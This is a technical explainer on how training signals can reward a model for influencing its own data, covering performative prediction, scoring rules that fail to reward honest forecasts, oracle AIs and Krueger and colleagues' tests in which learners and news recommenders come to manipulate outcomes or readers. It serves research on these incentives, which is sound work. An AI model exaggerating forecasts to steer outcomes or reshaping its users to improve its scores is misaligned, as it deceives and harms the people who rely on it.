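Without the −log q term, "flu" always scores log 0.2 = −1.61 and "cold" always scores log 0.05 = −3.00. Flu scores higher at every value of q, so training pushes q toward 1. The samples still come from the network, and the update still has the form of a policy gradient, but the network now learns to pick the most likely diagnosis instead of estimating how likely each one is. The −log q term acted as a bonus for answers the network seldom gives. Adding such a bonus to a reward is how control as inference, a known result, recasts reward maximization as inference. What the network learns therefore depends on how the samples are scored as well as on where they come from.

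If the hidden value is continuous, the program can often compute a sample as h = μ + σε, where μ and σ come from the network and ε is random noise from a fixed distribution. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) explain in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* that this moves the parameters out of the distribution and into the score. The data are fixed and the whole gradient is a loss term if ε counts as the data, but the data depend on the network if h does.

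The samples used to minimize a forward divergence can also come from the network instead of a simulator. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) describes a version of wake-sleep that estimates the forward gradient from the network's own draws, weighting each draw by p(x, h)/q(h|x). Suppose the network gives flu a probability of 0.9 and the program draws 100 samples. The 90 flu draws each have a weight of 0.2/0.9 and total 20, while the 10 cold draws each have a weight of 0.05/0.1 and total 5. Flu's share of the total weight is 0.8, and it would be the same, apart from sampling error, if the network had started at 0.5. The sampling distribution changes with the network, but the weights keep the objective distribution fixed at the posterior. The estimate is biased when there are few samples, but the bias disappears as their number grows.

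### When the network cannot represent the posterior

Minimising the divergence in either direction gives 0.8 because the clinic's network can output any probability. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues explain that when no setting of the network's parameters reproduces the posterior, the best approximation depends on the direction. The forward divergence tends to produce a distribution that is too spread out, and the reverse divergence tends to produce one that is too narrow.

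For example, suppose that two siblings are known to have the same illness, which is equally likely to be flu or a cold, but the network can only give each sibling an independent probability of flu. Forward training gives each sibling a 0.5 chance of flu, which puts half of the total probability on the impossible case in which their illnesses differ. The reverse divergence is infinite if the network gives that case any probability, so reverse training assigns probability 1 to a single shared illness, either flu or a cold, even though the other is just as likely.

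In *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025) compared forward and reverse training on many problems. Forward training came closer to the posterior when the task was to locate the centres of two clusters of points in five dimensions, a small problem whose posterior has several peaks. Reverse training did far better on a nonlinear regression problem with 25 inputs. With the same type of network and output, the average squared prediction error was about 102 for reverse training and 681 for forward training, compared with 832 for parameters drawn from the prior. They suggest that forward training may have averaged over several peaks, which can give a poor fit even when the parameters at each peak fit well.

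Forward training needs simulated pairs, whereas reverse training can use real observations because only the hidden values have to come from the network. In one test with a wrong simulator, the error on the true data was 14.7 for forward training and 0.16 for reverse training. The reverse method's error fell to 0.07 when it trained on observations from the true source. A fixed simulator keeps the network from affecting its data, but the network then learns the posterior under the simulator's assumptions, which may not match the world.

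### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds an object by a sequence of actions, such as adding building blocks to a molecule, and receives a reward R(h) for the finished object h. It is trained to produce each object with probability R(h)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible objects, whereas a standard reinforcement learner would look for the object with the highest reward. If the reward is the joint probability p(x, h), then Z is p(x) and the target is the posterior p(h | x).

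Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, proposed a loss for training such networks. For a sequence of actions τ that ends in h, it is

[log (Z · P(τ) / (R(h) · B(τ|h)))]²

P(τ) is the probability that the network takes this sequence. Training adjusts the estimate of Z along with the network. Several sequences may lead to the same molecule, so B(τ|h) divides the molecule's reward among them in shares that add up to 1. If the loss is zero for every sequence, P(τ) = R(h) · B(τ|h)/Z. Adding up P(τ) over all the sequences that end in h gives R(h)/Z, which is the target.

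In the clinic example each diagnosis takes one action, so B is 1 and zero loss means that Z · q = 0.2 and Z · (1 − q) = 0.05. Adding the two equations gives Z = 0.25, so q = 0.8. Neither equation depends on how often the program samples each diagnosis, so any sampling distribution with full support (one that gives every sequence some chance) leads to the same target if training reaches zero loss. If the program never sampled "cold", only the first equation would apply, and Z = 0.2 with q = 1 would satisfy it. The sampling frequencies also matter if the network can't satisfy all the equations at once, because they determine which errors count most.

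A GFlowNet can thus learn from sequences that some other policy produced, without correcting for the difference. Estimating the reverse divergence from such sequences, however, requires weighting each one as in the example of 100 draws. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) notes that these weights usually make the gradient very noisy.

When the sequences do come from the network, the two methods coincide. Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowNets and variational inference*, proved that the average gradient of the trajectory balance loss for the network's action probabilities is then exactly twice the gradient of the reverse divergence. In the clinic example with q = 0.5, the slopes in the log-odds of q are −0.69 for trajectory balance and −0.35 for the reverse divergence. The trajectory balance update treats the sampled sequences as fixed, so it contains only a loss term and gives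 the network no credit for sampling sequences on which its loss is low. The gradient of the reverse divergence, by contrast, consists entirely of a distribution term. The same update can therefore be the loss term of one objective and the distribution term of another, so we can't tell from the form of the gradient whether the network could gain by influencing the world.

### Sampling inside a computation and acting on a world that responds

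When the clinic's network draws "cold" during reverse training, the program looks up 0.05, computes a score and discards the draw without showing it to a patient. The draw doesn't affect the next patient or the number in the table. The posterior therefore stays at 0.8, and the network can improve its average score only by moving closer to it. The recommender, by contrast, can improve its score by changing its readers, because their later clicks depend on what it showed them.

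The update uses the same mathematics in both cases. Schulman and colleagues derive one estimator for random variables "which might be part of a probabilistic model or the external world". A policy gradient needs the score of each sample, but not how the sample led to it. An engineer could therefore replace the table lookup with a doctor's later verdict on the diagnosis without changing the gradient code. Training would then reward diagnoses that persuade the doctor, whether or not they are right. The version with h = μ + σε doesn't allow this swap because it needs the derivative of the score with respect to the sample, which a doctor's verdict doesn't provide.

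A response to the samples can matter even if it happens inside the computer. A recommender that trains on simulated readers affects no real person during training, but it gets credit for changing the simulated readers' tastes, and the same stories might change real readers' tastes too. So besides checking that the samples stay inside the computation, one has to check whether anything that determines the score, real or simulated, responds to them.

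LawZero's predictor has to meet this condition too, because it trains on internal samples as well as a fixed dataset. In the design Bengio and colleagues describe, a second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for an observation, and the program samples their truth values from the predictor. These samples can include imagined consequences of releasing a prediction, so Bengio and colleagues require that no training signal flow back to the predictor through the imagined release. Otherwise training could favor answers whose imagined consequences are easy to predict, even if nobody ever saw those answers.

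## What happens when a forecast changes the outcome it is scored on?

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. The bank's model has an ordinary supervised learning loss, but its predictions affect its data.

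A prediction that changes the outcome it is scored on is called performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the word comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one. Sometimes the only purpose of a forecast is to change the outcome. For example, some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate in order to help them, and each of these students who graduates because of that help makes the prediction look less accurate.

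### Two meanings of "the best model"

Perdomo and colleagues describe the influence with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data once someone has deployed the model with parameters θ. If z is one example, such as an applicant and whether they defaulted, the expected loss of a deployed model is

PR(θ) = Σ D(z; θ) · ℓ(z; θ)

They call this the performative risk. The parameters appear in both factors, so its gradient has both a loss term and a distribution term.

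A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is its loss on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. Retraining a stable model on that data gives the same model. If the model can't affect the data, the two definitions agree, and both describe ordinary supervised learning.

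Stability is much easier to check than optimality. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, one only has to deploy the model, collect the resulting data and see whether another model fits them better. To check optimality, one would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each flip comes with a feature x that is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts that the chance of heads is 1/2 + θx, and the true chance is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)x, where μ is the coin's bias without the forecast's influence and ε is the strength of that influence. The outcome is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

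Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, and consider the flips with x = 1. If the forecast is q and the true chance is t, the expected loss is

t(1 − t) + (q − t)²

The first part is the coin's unpredictability and the second is the forecast's error. When t is fixed, the best forecast is q = t. A stable model therefore has θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.133. It forecasts 0.633, which is also the true chance.

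To find the optimal model, we let t change with the forecast. Substituting both formulas into the expected loss gives

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

This is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2. The optimal model forecasts 0.70 when the true chance is 0.65, yet its expected loss is 0.2300, against 0.2322 for the stable model. The forecast error adds 0.0025 to its loss, but pushing the coin further from 50–50 reduces the unpredictable part by 0.0047.

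The gradient contains the same trade-off. Its loss term is 2(θ − μ − εθ) and its distribution term is −2εθ. At the stable forecast, the loss term is zero and the distribution term is −0.067, so an update that includes both would raise θ further. At the optimal forecast, the terms are 0.1 and −0.1, and they cancel. Both models have the same squared loss and face a coin that responds in the same way, so their forecasts differ only because the model that exaggerates includes the distribution term in its update and the model that forecasts truthfully leaves it out.

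The exaggeration grows as the forecast's influence gets stronger. At ε = 0.39, the optimal forecast is 0.95, but the true chance is only 0.78. If ε is negative, a forecast of heads makes heads less likely, and the optimal model understates the chance of heads instead. At ε = −0.25, it forecasts 0.567 when the true chance is 0.583, because a higher forecast would move the true chance closer to 0.5.

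Whether the lower loss is an improvement depends on what the loss is for. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimum typically more desirable because it achieves the lowest possible loss. That makes sense when the loss measures something people care about, such as money lost on bad loans. But if the loss is only used to get true forecasts, 0.70 is a worse answer than 0.633.

### When retraining settles down

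Companies often respond to shifting data by retraining. Suppose the coin's forecaster starts at 0.600, which would be right if the forecast didn't affect the coin. That forecast raises the true chance to 0.625, so the next model forecasts 0.625, and the one after that 0.631. Each round cuts the distance to the stable forecast by three quarters.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, or how far the distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the loss's gradient can change as the data or parameters change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the models get closer together if this factor is below 1.

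Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is certain to be 0 if the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 if it is lower. No single forecast is stable. If the model forecasts 1, the outcome is 0, so the retrained model forecasts 0. The outcome is then 1, and the cycle repeats. Real policies can create jumps like this, for instance when a school helps every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

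If the influence is weak, it matters little whether a model is stable or optimal. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the parameters of stable and optimal models differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is how quickly the loss can change with the data. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) warn in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* that a stable model can be a poor substitute for an optimal one when the influence is strong.

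### Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honesty

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Most work on these rules assumes this without saying so. An early exception is a 1956 paper by McCarthy that stated the assumption explicitly, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that when a forecast can affect a yes-or-no outcome, proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating that outcome. It also presented a class of rules that avoids the problem, in a model that includes audits.

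Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied the problem more generally in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They were motivated by a proposed kind of safe AI, often called an oracle, that only answers questions. They write f(p) for the probabilities that result from announcing the forecast p. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, f(p) = p, so that it matches what the forecaster believes after announcing it.

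They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, and every honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1, there is a world in which that forecast is the only honest one and some other forecast scores better. This happens because an honest forecaster gets a better expected score when the outcome is close to certain, as the rain forecaster would. If people nearly always make the forecast come true, a forecast near 0 or 1 gains more from the added certainty than it loses from being slightly wrong.

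Suppose that when a newspaper puts the chance of a concert selling out at p, the true chance becomes 0.9p + 0.06. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because only then does the forecast equal the true chance that results. Its expected log loss is 0.67. A forecast of 0.99 raises the true chance to 0.95 and has an expected log loss of 0.24. Anyone who checked the newspaper's accuracy would find an error of just 0.04, although the forecast is 0.39 above the honest one.

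When a forecast affects its own outcome, an honest forecast usually doesn't get the best expected score. At an honest forecast the loss term is zero, so the full gradient is just the distribution term. That term vanishes only if the forecast has no effect on the outcome at that point, or if the effect leaves the expected score unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if a smooth response f is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the randomness, the probability that an honest forecast between 0 and 1 is also the best-scoring one is zero.

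### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

They also found limits on the error, which is the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true chance. For a yes-or-no question and squared loss, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the forecast's distance from 1/2. The coin reaches this limit exactly, since its slope is 0.25, its best-scoring forecast is 0.2 above 1/2, and its error is 0.05. Because a forecast is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, the limit never exceeds half the steepest slope. For log loss, it never exceeds about 0.22 times the steepest slope.

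In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear responses to the forecast, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10. The simulations are highly simplified, and nobody knows how typical their responses are of real audiences.

For yes-or-no questions, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a scoring rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. To keep the coin forecaster's error below 0.01, the rule must penalize the same small misreport about 65 times as heavily near 2/3 as near 1/2. For an error below 0.001, the ratio must exceed 10¹⁸. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they expect an AI model trained this way to be much worse at predicting the low-stakes probabilities. They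 proved that every scoring rule that can guarantee an arbitrarily small error has exponentially uneven stakes.

When a forecast influences an outcome with three or more possible values, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the highest-scoring forecast is arbitrarily close to the true probabilities. A forecast about two outcomes can only move up or down, so a rule can penalize each small move in proportion to what it might gain. With three outcomes, the forecaster can misreport in one direction while the true probabilities shift in another. For any scoring rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case where such a misreport is penalized only slightly and shifts the true probabilities toward ones with a higher expected score. For weak influence, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence. A better scoring rule can't solve the problem in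 general, so a designer who wants accurate forecasts has to change how training treats the influence.

### Several self-fulfilling forecasts

Honesty may also leave more than one answer. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If it announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

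f(p) = p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all honest. A reader who checked past forecasts of 0.9 against the outcomes would find them perfectly calibrated, even though the bank would probably have survived if the forecast had been 0.1.

A scoring rule favours some of these honest forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a strictly proper rule never ranks an honest forecast highest if it lies between other honest ones. Here the expected log loss, where lower is better, is 0.67 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0.33 for both 0.1 and 0.9. The rule therefore favours forecasts that make the outcome more predictable, whether that outcome is a run or survival.

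If we also allow inaccurate forecasts, the tie breaks in favor of predicting a run. Forecasting a run with probability 0.97 makes the true probability 0.94 and gives the lowest expected log loss, 0.25. The best forecast near the other end has a loss of about 0.30. A forecaster that minimized this loss, taking its influence on the outcome into account, would help cause a bank collapse, even though the loss has no term that rewards one.

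The exponential rules that make forecasts nearly accurate have a related flaw. Under these rules, the score for an honest report always rises with the probability of one of the two outcomes. If the designer happened to label the run as that outcome, the forecast near 0.9 would score higher.

Retraining selects among the honest forecasts in another way. If each new forecast equals the true probability that the last one produced, a starting forecast below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and one above 0.6 leads to 0.9. The process never compares the two endpoints, so it doesn't push toward the more predictable one. It could still end at the run, because of where it happened to start. (What a deployed predictor should do when several answers are self-fulfilling is a question for its designers, which consequence-invariant training has to address separately.)

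### Which updates lead to which forecast

Suppose a program announces a forecast, observes the outcome, and then adjusts the forecast to reduce its loss on that outcome. The update treats the outcome as given, even though it depended on the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the average update is then exactly the loss term. They write it with a stop-gradient on the outcome probabilities, which means treating those probabilities as constant when computing the update. Under suitable conditions, such as when the outcome responds weakly enough to the forecast, these updates converge to an honest forecast. For the coin, they lead to 0.633.

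A policy gradient, with the forecast as the action and its score as the reward, leads to a forecast of 0.70. But the incentive is weak, because the two forecasts differ in expected loss by only 0.0022, while the loss on a single flip varies by well over 0.1. The program would need roughly 43,000 flips with each forecast before the difference reached two standard errors. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive to exaggerate is present from the start, but a short training run might not reveal it.

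Some researchers estimate the distribution term directly. Cyffers and colleagues note that this requires knowing what would happen to the data under parameters that nobody has deployed. Their own method assumes that the model transforms a fixed population in a known way, for example by shifting every rejected applicant's features by an amount that depends on its parameters. The program can then differentiate through the shift.

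Kehrenberg and colleagues describe performative prediction as closer to a bandit than to full reinforcement learning, because the environment's response depends only on the current model. A discount factor of zero therefore wouldn't remove the credit for influencing the outcome, since the influence takes effect within a single step. A stop-gradient removes that credit only from the update that contains it. The learner may still learn to influence the outcome in another way, such as through a search over training settings that compares total scores.

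### External regret and policy regret

Researchers who study learning over many rounds often measure performance by regret, which is the learner's loss minus the loss of the best alternative in hindsight. When forecasts affect outcomes, researchers can compute the alternative's loss in two ways. For external regret, they score the alternative forecast on the outcomes that occurred. For policy regret, they score it on the outcomes that would have occurred if the learner had announced it instead.

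For the coin, comparing each forecast with the best constant alternative gives the following averages per flip.

| Forecast | True chance | Expected loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 | 0.0006 | 0.0050 |
| 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 | 0 | 0.0022 |
| 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The stable forecast has no external regret and the optimal forecast has no policy regret.

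Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret because they thought external regret lost much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to the learner's past actions. External regret then compares the learner's loss with the loss from playing different actions while the opponent still reacts to the learner's real ones, which could not actually happen. A learner could keep its external regret low by "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", as they put it. It could find an action that the opponent always answers with the maximum loss, whatever the learner does next. The learner would then lose heavily in every round, but its external regret would stay low because every alternative would lose just as much.

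Low policy regret is harder to achieve. Arora and colleagues proved that no learner can guarantee it against every opponent, because an opponent can let the learner's first action decide all later losses. In their proof, the learner has zero external regret, but its policy regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and then update on the block's average loss. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret then grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds, so the average regret per round goes to zero. This works because the block's average loss includes the action's delayed effects, just as a reward that counts a month's clicks includes the delayed effects of the recommender's choices.

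*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds that external regret has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts. External regret scores the alternatives on the outcomes that actually occurred, even though choosing an alternative could have changed those outcomes. This is a defect if the goal is to choose good actions, but it is useful if the goal is to make true forecasts. A forecaster can't reduce its external regret by making the outcome more predictable, because that would reduce the alternatives' losses too.

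For this reason, Oesterheld and colleagues use a regret that holds the outcomes fixed. Their comparison is more demanding than the one in the table, since the rival is given each forecast and the true probabilities it produces. They proved that this average regret vanishes if and only if the average prediction error does. They also found that a prediction market gives nearly honest forecasts if each trader has a small weight, since no trader can gain much by moving the price to influence the outcome.

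### From low external regret to stability

Earlier proofs that learning leads to stability assumed that the data respond weakly and smoothly to the model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed that assumption. They proved that if a learning algorithm has low external regret on the data its own models produce, a uniform mixture of those models is performatively stable, however the data respond. The mixture uses one of the models, picked at random, for each prediction. No single alternative model can improve on the mixture by more than the total regret divided by the number of rounds.

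The proof splits the mixture's disadvantage against a fixed alternative into the regret on the outcomes that occurred and the difference between those outcomes and their probabilities. This difference averages to zero because each outcome is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces.

The earlier example without a stable forecast shows how the mixture helps. Suppose the program retrains on the whole record instead of only the latest outcome, so that each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, the forecasts run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. In the long run, half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. No constant forecast would have scored noticeably better on that record, so the mixture is stable in the limit.

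But the mixture isn't honest in the sense that Oesterheld and colleagues use. Every forecast in it is close to 1/2, even though each outcome is certain once the program has announced its forecast. A rival who knew each forecast would have had no loss. A mixture's stability only means that no single replacement would do better on average over the data that all its models produced.

The restriction to mixtures is hard to avoid. A single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof that finding it can be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Their result also needs an algorithm with low external regret. The earlier work they rely on for this covers gradient descent and retraining on all past data, but only for convex losses, roughly those shaped like a single bowl. A neural network's loss usually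 isn't convex in its parameters, so these regret guarantees don't apply directly.

Within those limits, the theorem holds even when several learners influence the same data, as when competing navigation apps all affect the traffic. Another version covers data that depend on the whole history of past models, such as the listening habits of people who have followed a music service's playlists for years. This version guarantees that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the sequence of data that occurred.

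Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common learning procedures don't produce runaway feedback loops. But a procedure can still settle on a bad result. They cite earlier work in which, in some examples, stable solutions have the highest performative risk of any solution. In the bank example, the forecast of 0.9 is stable and has no external regret, but there is a run on the bank nine times out of ten.

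## Can a learner that gets no credit for its influence still come to use it?

The coin forecaster kept giving honest forecasts when its updates left out the distribution term, but other parts of training might still reward influence. To test this, Krueger and colleagues built small environments in which a learner could improve its later scores by changing its later data, even though its own updates gave it no credit for doing so.

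Two of the environments are called unit tests, after the checks that programmers run on single parts of a program. A learner fails if it uses its influence. Both environments are extremely simple, so a learner that passes probably does so because the incentive was hidden from it, not because it was too weak to act on it.

### Paying now for an easier question later

In the prediction test, the learner forecasts two random numbers at every step, with no information to go on, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the most accurate forecast is 0 for each. The second number always has a variance of 1. The first number normally has a variance of σ², but it is always zero if the learner's previous forecast for the *second* number was above 0.5.

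Suppose σ² is 1. Forecasting 0 for both numbers then gives an average total error of 2 per step. If the learner forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, its average error on that number rises to about 1.25, but from the next step on it makes no error on the first. The total falls to about 1.25, so there is an incentive to forecast the second number badly.

Gradient descent doesn't follow this incentive. The expected gradient of the current loss with respect to the second forecast, ŷ₂, is 2ŷ₂, so training pushes ŷ₂ back toward 0. The reduction in loss appears one step later, in the error on the first number, and doesn't affect the update to ŷ₂. In the experiments, plain gradient descent passed the test.

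The same situation could arise in language-model training. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about how AI systems might come to optimize for more than their current task, describes a model whose performance determines which documents it sees next. Such a model could improve its overall score by doing badly at first and then getting easier documents.

### A game against one's past self

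The other unit test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent's opponent is itself, one step earlier. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The discount factor is zero, so the designer wants an agent that maximizes only the current reward, which means always defecting. An agent that mostly cooperates has failed, because it gives up current reward to improve its future situation.

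If p is the probability of cooperating, the long-run average reward is p/2 − 1/2, which has a slope of +1/2 in p. A policy gradient with a discount of zero treats the probability of having cooperated last time as a constant, so the slope it follows is −1/2. The same kind of truncated update made the recommender choose the teaser. Agents trained this way learned to defect and passed the test.

Joe Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* (2023) raises a doubt about this result. An agent that has just cooperated gets more reward than it expected, so the update might strengthen whatever policy led it there. But the extra reward strengthens the agent's current action, whether that is cooperation or defection. Since the probabilities of the two actions always add up to 1, a bonus that both receive does not shift them on average.

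### Keeping the best learners

Krueger and colleagues then kept these updates unchanged and added population-based training, a method for tuning settings automatically. It trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it ranks the learners by their latest score. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate.

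With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and the rewards were unchanged. Failures were more common with larger populations, which make it more likely that some learner uses its influence by chance, and with shorter intervals, which give the program more opportunities to copy. The experiments with the game compared populations of 10, 100 and 1,000.

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop has a longer horizon than the updates inside it. After several steps, a learner that nearly always cooperates will usually have just received a reward of 0, and one that nearly always defects will have received −1/2. Copying the higher scorer therefore spreads cooperation, although each learner's own updates push it toward defection.

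To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy gradient that maximized total reward over the interval. Learners still failed, but only when the interval was longer than one step. The problem therefore isn't specific to population-based training.

Population-based training, however, also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step. The program then ranked learners on one reward, so a longer horizon can't explain the cooperation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training exploits a correlation. A learner's parameters usually change little between steps, so a learner that is likely to cooperate now probably also cooperated on the previous step, which raises its current reward.

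In one example, five agents all cooperate and get 0. One agent switches to defection and gets 1/2, so the program replaces one of the others with a copy of it. On the next step the copy gets 1/2, but the original defector gets −1/2 because of its own earlier defection. The program replaces the older defector with a copy of the newer one, which changes nothing. One step later both defectors get −1/2 while the three cooperators still get 0, and the program starts replacing defectors with copies of cooperators. Defection never takes over, even though the program ranks agents only by their latest reward.

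This copying is a form of credit for influence, because it favors learners that are in a good situation as a result of their earlier actions. A designer who checks only how far into the future the score extends would miss this credit.

### The same correlation without an outer loop

Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. With a discount of zero, an action's estimate is the average reward the agent has received when taking it. Krueger and colleagues let their agent pick an action at random one time in ten.

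If the agent's past action had nothing to do with its current one, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, so the agent would learn to defect. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so it keeps getting 0 in a run of cooperation and −1/2 in a run of defection. An occasional random defection after cooperating earns 1/2 and raises the agent's estimate for defection. If this estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, the agent begins a run of defection, and the low rewards pull the estimate back down.

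In three of the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Across 30 runs, including those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated, with both estimates near −0.07. The behavior persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

These failures occurred only when the experimenters made every agent start as if it had just cooperated and gave it one artificial memory of defecting and getting −1/2. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect. The agent also couldn't see its previous action. If it could, it would keep separate estimates for having just cooperated and having just defected, and defection would be better by 1/2 in both cases. So the experiment shows that a discount of zero doesn't guarantee that a learner will ignore the future, but it is poor evidence of how often such failures happen in practice.

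### Giving the benefit to someone else

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping. The program keeps as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy after each step. A learner that cooperates gives up 1/2 in reward, and the resulting reward of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. Cooperating therefore helps a competitor, which counts against the learner in the ranking.

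Context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior almost to the level of plain training in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. For Q-learning, context swapping prevented every failure.

The method assumes that the copies don't affect one another and that a learner can move between them without facing a new task. Both conditions are easy to meet in a two-action game but harder with readers of a news site.

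### A simulated news site

The third environment has ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. The top article makes readers of that type more interested in similar articles. It also changes how often they visit, depending on how much it interests them. The recommender is a small neural network, trained by supervised learning to predict clicks.

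The experimenters built the simulation so that any recommender changes its readers. To test whether selecting recommenders for accuracy would increase this change, they ran 20 trials comparing ordinary training with population-based training, which ranked 20 recommenders by accuracy every 10 steps.

Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner. It also made the mix of readers change faster, and the readers' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of reader left.

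A recommender that learns faster might also change its readers faster, even if training doesn't select for changing them. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders with the same accuracy. The ones from population-based training had changed their readers less than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This suggests that a recommender has to be fairly accurate before selection can favor its influence.

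That comparison only partly separates skill from influence. Clicks are easier to predict when readers are alike, so a recommender can be accurate partly because its audience has narrowed. Two recommenders with 70% accuracy may therefore differ in skill. The pattern held only when the site started with a fairly even mix of readers and that mix changed faster than the readers' interests did.

Context swapping didn't work in this environment. It had no significant effect on how much readers changed under population-based training, and under ordinary training it mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the copies of the site become different from one another, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next.

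### Why gradient descent might not pay for manipulation

In *Partial Agency* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski had already offered an explanation of why ordinary training would pass such tests. If a network makes tomorrow's question much easier by answering today's slightly worse, today's update weakens whatever parts produced the worse answer. Tomorrow's update then strengthens the parts that answered the easier question well, whether or not they helped make it easier.

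Demski compares the parts that only take advantage of the easy question to parasites. They gain as much from the question as the manipulative part does, without the loss that manipulating involves. Over time they grow and the manipulative part shrinks, until the manipulation stops. The manipulation could continue if the same part of the network happened to do both jobs, but Demski thinks this arrangement would be fragile.

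In the two-number test the jobs are completely separate, because using influence makes one forecast worse and the other better. A large network uses many of the same parameters for every question, so the test may make gradient descent look safer than it is.

Demski's parasites also help explain the other results. In population-based training, each learner has its own environment, so no other learner benefits when it cooperates. Context swapping works because it lets the other learners benefit too, which makes them parasites.

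One commenter on *Partial Agency* proposed a simpler explanation. Training algorithms usually treat their examples as independent draws from one distribution, so they cannot represent the effect of one answer on the next question. Demski replied that the independence assumption is not the cause, because the same thing happens in Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that does not assume independence and weights every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and past accuracy.

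For example, suppose two hypotheses start with equal weight, and one incurs an extra 0.1 in log loss each round to make later data more predictable. Both predict the easier data equally well. After 50 rounds, the manipulative hypothesis has less than 1% of the other's weight, so it has too little influence on the combined forecast to manipulate the data.

Another commenter argued that evolutionary algorithms would tend to produce models that sacrifice present performance for the future, but later withdrew the argument. Demski had doubted that the effect would last, but experiments by Krueger and colleagues suggest that it can, at least when every learner keeps the benefits of its own behavior.

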